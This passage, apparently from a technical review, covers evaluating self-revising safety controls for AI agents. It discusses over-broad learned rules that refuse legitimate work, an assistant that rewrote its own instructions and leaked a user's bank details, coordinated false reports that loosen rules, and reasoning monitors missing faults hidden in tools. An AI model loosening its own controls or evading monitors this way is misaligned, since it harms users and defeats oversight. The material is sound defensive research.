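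Both studies measure how well a guard judges recorded or described actions. They don't show how an agent behaves after a refusal, or how much harm the guard would prevent in use.

### False and malicious reports

People may file false reports in good faith. If the office assistant refuses to send the price list to an outsider, a salesperson who wanted to send it may report the refusal as a mistake. An attacker with access to a few employees' accounts could submit similar reports on purpose. These coordinated reports would all support the same rule, whereas random errors, like those in LiSA's tests, point in different directions and partly cancel out.

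VEPA's test with wrong labels only on prompt injections is a better guide, and the system performed reasonably well, although one of the other baselines scored within 0.02 of it. But neither LiSA nor VEPA counts how many different people submitted the feedback behind a rule. One person could give a rule enough support by submitting the same complaint five times on LiSA or 13 times on VEPA. SafeCoEvo is more vulnerable, because its revising model treats the feedback as true and can write a lesson after a single task.

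A team can see these problems in the logs only if each rule's record includes who submitted the supporting reports, when, and about which tasks. The team should be suspicious if a rule became active after a burst of reports from one account or within one afternoon. It should also look closely at any rule that loosens a restriction and is supported only by people whose requests the assistant had refused. Counting each person once per incident would make such rules harder to create, and rules that widen access can go through the approval process described earlier.

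### Rules that are too narrow or too broad

Rules learned during use can also overfit. For example, a rule might forbid the assistant to share the July price list but no other document. Such a rule almost never matches in the logs, while similar failures keep occurring in cases it doesn't name. SafeCoEvo tries to prevent this by banning rules that name particular tools or tasks, and VEPA can merge or rewrite narrow rules.

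The opposite mistake is to write a rule that is too broad, such as "never share files with outsiders", which blocks the brochures again. A rule like this tends to cause repeated refusals in jobs that have little in common with the failure behind it. The 17% and 23% in SafeCoEvo's held-out results might reflect lessons applied too broadly, since unsafe outcomes rose and completed tasks fell, but Cheng and colleagues don't trace the cause.

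A rule that blocks too much can also seem more justified than it is. Once it stops an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have done harm, so only a complaint can show that the rule was wrong. Employees who have found another way to send their files may not bother to complain. The team can correct for this by reviewing a random sample of refusals and using the results as feedback. It should also sample allowed actions, because unnoticed leaks go unreported too.

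### Rules that contradict each other

Two sensible lessons can conflict. One may require the assistant to send suppliers whatever documents they need for an order, while another forbids sending prices outside the company. Both apply when a supplier asks for the price list to complete an order.

When two text lessons conflict, the result depends on which of them the system retrieves and how the model weighs them. In the logs, similar requests would get different decisions, often with both lessons in the model's context. Finding these conflicts requires the harness to record each decision and the lessons the model received for it. LiSA writes local rules for some of these conflicts but leaves the final choice to the guard's model. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting lessons may build up as SafeCoEvo's written controls grow, and give this as a reason for training the guard.

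VEPA would reject a pair like this before either rule could cause trouble, as long as the language model describes the action correctly. But its check covers only the rules it has learned, so a learned rule could still conflict with an instruction in the system prompt or a permission rule that someone wrote by hand.

### Lessons that outlive their tool

The hardest faulty rules to detect may be those that were once correct. Suppose VEPA learns a rule that allows share links with no stated audience, because the file service limits them to colleagues, and 40 labelled cases support it. If the service then starts making such links public, the rule becomes unsafe even though the old cases still support it.

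The longer a rule has worked, the more harm it can do before contrary reports end its use. Under VEPA's formula, a rule with 40 supporting cases would stay active after the first report of a leak but not after the second. A rule with 200 would stay active until the tenth report. LiSA's looser gate would keep a rule with 40 supporting reports in use until about 20 reports contradicted it.

Writing a replacement is even harder, because VEPA checks each new rule against all the labelled cases it has kept, including those from before the change. A rule that refuses these calls would start with 40 contradictions and need more than 750 supporting cases to become active. The search would also count the refusal as making previously correct decisions wrong. These safeguards work well against wrong rules, but they also hinder rules that are correct only because of the change.

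The tests of SafeCoEvo, LiSA and VEPA never change a tool's behaviour partway through, so they don't measure this problem. A team could reduce it by recording the tool's version with every piece of evidence. When a new version changes what a call does, only cases from that version should count towards rules about the call. Those rules would have little evidence behind them at first, so the team could rely on human approval until more cases accumulate.

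When a new tool version makes a lesson outdated, the logs show months of supporting cases and then contradictions within days of the release. Waiting for those contradictions means waiting for harm, so it is better to search for lessons whose latest supporting case is older than the tool's current version. SafeCoEvo's lessons don't name tools, which helps them apply elsewhere but makes this search harder, because the team would have to trace each lesson back to its trajectories to see which tools the agent used.

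VEPA can apply an existing rule to a new tool, such as `create_share_link`, without any new evidence if its fixed list of fields and values can describe what the tool does. If the list can't describe it, the language model enters "unknown". A rule that allows sharing whenever the recipient is "not external" would then match, because "unknown" isn't "external", unless the rule also excludes unknown recipients. A sudden rise in "unknown" values after an update is therefore a sign that the list no longer fits the tools. Nguyen and colleagues leave revising the list to future work, so people would have to extend it themselves.

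The system can attribute a late report to the wrong version of a tool. If a customer complains in March about a link from January, and the tool changed in February, the complaint is about the old version. Without the version number in the trajectory, the system would count it against the new one and might write a rule to fix a fault that no longer exists.

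## Testing whether revised controls beat fixed ones

A company that revises its controls after every update to its agent should check whether the revisions make the agent safer. It can't tell from its own records, because the agent and the controls change together. If leaks become more common after an update that adds a tool, the tool may be the cause, even if the revised controls prevented many other leaks.

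### The two-by-two test

In a fair test, both versions of the agent do the same tasks under both versions of the controls. In this invented example for the office assistant, "unsafe" is the share of attacked tasks in which the assistant takes an unsafe action, and the legitimate tasks are ones that both versions of the assistant can do.

| | Old controls | Revised controls |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant, without share links | 4% unsafe, 80% utility | 3% unsafe, 80% utility |
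| New assistant, with share links | 10% unsafe, 78% utility | 5% unsafe, 81% utility |

The benefit of revision is the difference between the two sets of controls on the new assistant. With *R* as the unsafe rate and *U* as utility,

safety benefit = *R*(new, old controls) − *R*(new, revised controls) = 10 − 5 = 5 points

utility benefit = *U*(new, revised controls) − *U*(new, old controls) = 81 − 78 = 3 points.

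The company's records would contain only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Between those cells, unsafe actions rise from 4% to 5%, so a useful revision would look harmful.

The top row shows that the revision would have helped by one point if the assistant had never changed, so the other four points come from adapting the controls to the update. If the benefit were five points in both rows, the revision would be a general improvement that the team could have made at any time. The studies of SHE, EvoSafeHarness and SafeEvolve kept the tools the same during revision, so their main results belong in the top row.

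*Safe Personal RSI* comes closest to filling the table, although it changes an assistant's instructions and not its tools. It tests Qwen3-14B on the original instructions with and without a handwritten rule about authorisation, and on the edited instructions without the rule. It has no result for the edited instructions with the rule on that model and set of attacks.

### Two further comparisons

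Beating the old controls shows little, since any engineer who noticed the share-link tool would have edited the email rule. The team should therefore test two more sets of controls on the new assistant. The figures are again invented.

| Controls on the new assistant | Unsafe | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Old controls | 10% | 78% |
| Revised repeatedly by a program | 5% | 81% |
| Revised once by an expert | 5% | 80% |
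| Strict from the start and never revised | 2% | 55% |

The third row compares continual revision with ordinary maintenance. With these figures, continual revision is no better after one update. The expert's version might do worse after a second or third update, so the team should repeat the test after each one without changing that version.

The health assistant's results are a reason for caution, because a single handwritten rule did as well as the automated repair on GPT-5.6 Luna. *Safe Personal RSI* also notes that the model writing the repair had been given general rules about authorisation, so it didn't have to discover them from the failures.

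Strict controls, in the last row, may block a new tool that nobody has reviewed. In the EvoSafeHarness tests, Progent, a strict control of this kind, was about as safe as the revised controls but completed far fewer legitimate tasks. A company whose agent makes payments might accept that loss. Before it sees the results, it should decide how much utility it would give up for fewer unsafe actions. Otherwise, it may choose a standard that favours the system it has already built.

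### A head start for the revised controls

Revised controls often start from a better design than the fixed controls they are tested against. SHE, for example, had half the attack success rate of the fixed control before its first revision. A test therefore has to include the system's own starting version to measure the effect of revision alone.

Cheng and colleagues include this version of SafeCoEvo in their main experiment. About a third of the gain in completed tasks over the guard alone came from the initial written controls, before any revision. In another experiment with a different guard, SingGuard, unsafe outcomes fell from 37.25% with the guard alone to 11.30% with evolving written controls. The researchers credit the evolution, but they didn't test the initial controls without revision in this experiment, so those controls could account for part of the fall.

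Fixed controls may also receive less expert attention, as in EvoSafeHarness, where each fixed control had one version for every model and domain. The two repair tests in *Safe Personal RSI* show how much the choice of fixed control can matter. On GPT-5.6 Luna, a handwritten rule about authorisation in general matched the repair. The rule used for comparison on Qwen3-14B prohibited only the sharing of passwords and verification codes, and it lowered violations from 58 to 56 in 84 runs, far less than the repair did. The second test also used stronger attacks, but a rule about passwords could hardly have prevented the disclosure of health records. A fair test would give the expert and the program the same information, examples of failures and number of trial runs.

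Methods of revising controls also differ in quality, so a good result for one is weak evidence that another works. Li and colleagues adapted Meta-Harness, a general program for improving harnesses, to safety and tested it on Agent-SafetyBench with GLM-5.2. They calculated scores on held-out tasks by subtracting the attack success rate from utility under attack. Meta-Harness's controls scored 47.3, EvoSafeHarness scored 61.9, and the agent with no defence scored 52.0, so by this measure Meta-Harness's controls were worse than none.

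### Familiar tasks, unreliable judges and static attackers

Testing controls on the tasks used to revise them favors rules that fit only those tasks, as EvoSafeHarness's searches without a critic showed. When tasks arrive in sequence, the team can score the system on each one before the system learns from it, as Nguyen and colleagues do with each new batch of cases.

Developers sometimes know about tasks that were kept from their program. *Safe Personal RSI* kept 13 of its 28 attacks out of the repair process, and on those the transferred repair reduced violations from 29 to 5 in 39 runs. But the researchers already knew these kinds of attack and had used them in earlier exploration. For an agent that keeps gaining tools, the team should also hold out some tools, so that nobody can write a rule with them in mind.

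The judge that scores the runs can also distort the result. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) had people check 70 safety verdicts from the judge in *SEABench*, their benchmark for assistants that rewrite their own harnesses. In this sample, the judge caught every unsafe run but wrongly flagged two safe ones, about 4% of the safe runs. With that error rate, if the true unsafe rates under two sets of controls were 10% and 5%, the measured rates would be about 13.6% and 8.8%. The difference would shrink only slightly, but perfect controls would appear to fail about 4% of the time.

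The judge's errors are more harmful if their rate depends on the controls. Suppose 10% of runs are unsafe under both sets, but the revised controls lead the agent to describe its actions in more careful language. If the judge misses one unsafe run in 20 under the old controls and one in three under the revised ones, the reported rates will be 9.5% and 6.7%, and the revision will appear to help even though the share of unsafe runs hasn't changed. Checking the environment directly, for example by opening the link from outside the company, avoids this problem. Where a judgment is unavoidable, someone who doesn't know which controls were in use should review a sample from each set.

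Revised controls have an advantage over fixed ones if they were revised using the same attacks that the test replays. Attackers can also adapt to new controls. Li and colleagues let an attacker adapt only against EvoSafeHarness, so their test can't show whether a fixed defence would have resisted such an attacker better. A fair comparison would let the attacker adapt separately to each set of controls, with the same number of attempts against each.

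### How many tasks the test needs

EvoSafeHarness's main experiment has 35 direct and 35 indirect attacks for each combination of model and domain. If none of 35 independent attacks succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper bound *u* on the true success rate satisfies

(1 − *u*)³⁵ = 0.05,

which gives *u* ≈ 8.2%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on finance tasks, no direct attack succeeded under EvoSafeHarness, CaMeL, DRIFT, Progent or no defence at all. These five results can't show which set of controls is best, or whether the agent needs any.

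Comparing two rates takes many more tasks. Suppose the unsafe rate is *p*₁ under the old controls and *p*₂ under the revised ones. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual two-sided 5% level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent tasks.

| Old controls | Revised controls | Tasks in each group |
|---|---|---|
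| 40% unsafe | 20% unsafe | About 80 |
| 20% unsafe | 10% unsafe | About 200 |
| 10% unsafe | 5% unsafe | About 430 |
| 2% unsafe | 1% unsafe | About 2,300 |

Each row halves the risk, but the number of tasks needed to measure the improvement rises steeply as unsafe actions become rarer. Improvements are therefore hardest to measure in controls that already work well.

Running the same tasks under both the revised and the fixed controls can reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose the revision prevents an unsafe action in 6% of tasks and causes one in another 1%, so the rate of unsafe actions falls from 10% to 5%. A paired test then needs about 220 tasks, each run twice.

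In SafeCoEvo's held-out test, unsafe outcomes occurred in 7.67% of 300 tasks (about 23) when the guard had retrained once and 5.67% (about 17) when it had learned from the whole run, a difference of only about six tasks. Between two separate groups of 300, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. Both versions faced the same tasks, so a paired test could be more sensitive. But a net reduction of six would be convincing only if the extra training made no previously safe task unsafe, and Cheng and colleagues don't report how the outcomes of individual tasks changed.

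*RAIL Guard* (2026) compared agents with and without checks on their text, in 1,600 runs each. The unsafe rate was 10.6% without the checks and 8.1% with them. The reported *p*-value was 0.060, just above the usual 0.05 limit. Calculating it directly from those rates gives about 0.015, so the reported value probably includes a correction for multiple comparisons. A team that tests many revisions needs such a correction too.

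All these calculations assume independent tasks, and repeated runs of one task aren't independent. The health assistant's zero violations in 84 runs on GPT-5.6 Luna came from 28 attacks, each run three times. The upper bound on its violation rate is between 3.5%, which assumes every run was independent, and about 10%, which assumes repeating an attack added no information. Similarly, 200 of SafeCoEvo's 300 held-out tasks come from four scenarios, so they contain less information than 200 unrelated tasks.

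Utility needs its own sample-size calculation, because finding no significant drop in a small test doesn't mean that utility stayed the same. If the agent completes 80% of its legitimate tasks under both sets of controls, the team needs about 790 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of more than five percentage points.

### SEABench's evolving assistants

Das and colleagues compare assistants that learn from their work with copies that don't. They revise the assistant rather than a separate set of controls, so their results are relevant to the left-hand column of the two-by-two table.

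The assistant works for a fictional user, Alice, whose mail, calendar, finances and health records fill 89 files. Each of 48 sequences has five learning tasks followed by five safety tests. While learning, the assistant can rewrite one part of its harness (its standing instructions, its memory, or its tools and skills). No attacker is involved. The researchers then switch learning off and give the safety tests to both the changed assistant and an unchanged copy.

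In one sequence, an assistant running on Grok 4.3 gave itself a permanent instruction to include full insurance details in all administrative work. Alice later asked it to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, and it included her insurance numbers and bank account details in the message. The copy protected those details. However, Alice had explicitly asked for them in her request, so some companies might not count the message as a failure.

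The totals cover three models and all three parts of the harness.

| | Learning assistant | Unchanged copy |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, final tests | 340 of 720 (47.2%) | 257 of 720 (35.7%) |
| Unsafe, final tests | 316 of 720 (43.9%) | 0 of 720 |
| Unsafe, all versions of the tests | 1,105 of 3,435 (32.2%) | 833 of 3,435 (24.3%) |

The zero is partly due to the method, in which a program rewrote each test up to five times to find a version where the copy stayed safe and the learning assistant failed. The bottom row is a better guide because it includes every version the program tried. In that row, only the learning assistant failed in 514 cases and only the copy failed in 242, so learning also prevented some failures. The difference of eight points may still be too large, because the search targeted the learning assistant's failures. Das and colleagues also report very small *p*-values,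 but their calculation assumes that versions of the same test are independent.

The effect is in the same direction as in the memory experiments by Zhao and colleagues, where agents became less safe after learning from harmless tasks. Together, the two studies are good evidence that an agent's existing protections can become inadequate without an attacker, but neither shows that revised controls would solve the problem.

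Das and colleagues also tried a monitor that reads the model's reasoning before the assistant answers. For Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by new instructions or memories, but only 54.8% of those caused by new tools or skills. The reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in a tool's code. For instance, one new tool removed sensitive details only if the assistant requested it.

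Five learning tasks are also few compared with months of use. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues found little evidence about whether repairs last once an agent starts learning again. Blocking one leak may leave in place the memory or skill that caused it. A longer test should therefore let the assistant continue learning after each revision, and then check whether old failures return.

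### Tests that change the tools

A limited search of arXiv found no study that compares fixed and revised safety controls after changing an agent's tools, though one may exist elsewhere. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) reports that nobody has tested a related question, how personal agents adapt to a changed tool when their memories and habits still fit the old one.

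Some studies change the tools but measure only how well agents complete tasks. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) uses a language model to alter tools on 123 real MCP servers and tests 12 models on the altered tools. In one case, a new parameter description included an instruction to look up station codes before searching for train tickets. The agent then searched only two stations instead of covering both cities, and its score fell from perfect to 5. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) tests agents in a large, changing collection of tools, and the best agent completed 42.3% of its tasks. A safety test could reuse the tool changes from these benchmarks, but it would need to add attacks and a check for unsafe actions.

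Other studies test fixed controls on unfamiliar tools but don't compare them with revised ones. EvoSafeHarness's frozen controls, for example, did well on AgentDyn. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up defences on 55 file-system tasks and tested them in eight new domains, including shopping and databases. Across three models, attacks succeeded 41.0% to 63.4% of the time without a defence and 0.0% to 6.8% of the time with the paper's own method, ReDiR. Revising ReDiR could have reduced attack success only slightly further, so a test of revised controls should compare them with fixed ones designed to work across many tools.

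*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tests changes in permissions more directly. It reverses an agent's permissions and compares agents that use a saved copy of the old policy with agents that read the current one. Those with the old copy broke the current policy in 50% of cases, probably because the current policy authorised only half the test cases. Checking the policy's version blocked the wrong actions but could also block permitted ones. When agents read the new policy before proposing an action, they proposed all 120 permitted actions, while agents with outdated proposals supplied none of them. This is good evidence for using current permissions, but someone had already written the correct new policy, and the tools didn't change.

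*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) tests guards as threats change. After the security company Sangfor revised its small guard several times, the guard overtook larger fixed guards on six new kinds of threat. The revisions targeted those threats, so the comparison favored the revised guard. Sangfor was also testing its own product.

The missing experiment could combine these methods. A team could alter tools as *MCPEvol-Bench* does, write attacks and legitimate tasks for each change, and run the four combinations in the two-by-two table, along with the expert's version and the strict one. The results would be more useful if the changes were real, like the drift in behaviour that *ProbeID* (2026) found in seven tools over about 11 weeks, or the official releases Kim and Kang used, which changed what a valid call does. The team would also need many different tool changes, because 430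 tasks about one share-link tool would mainly test how well the revised controls handle share links.
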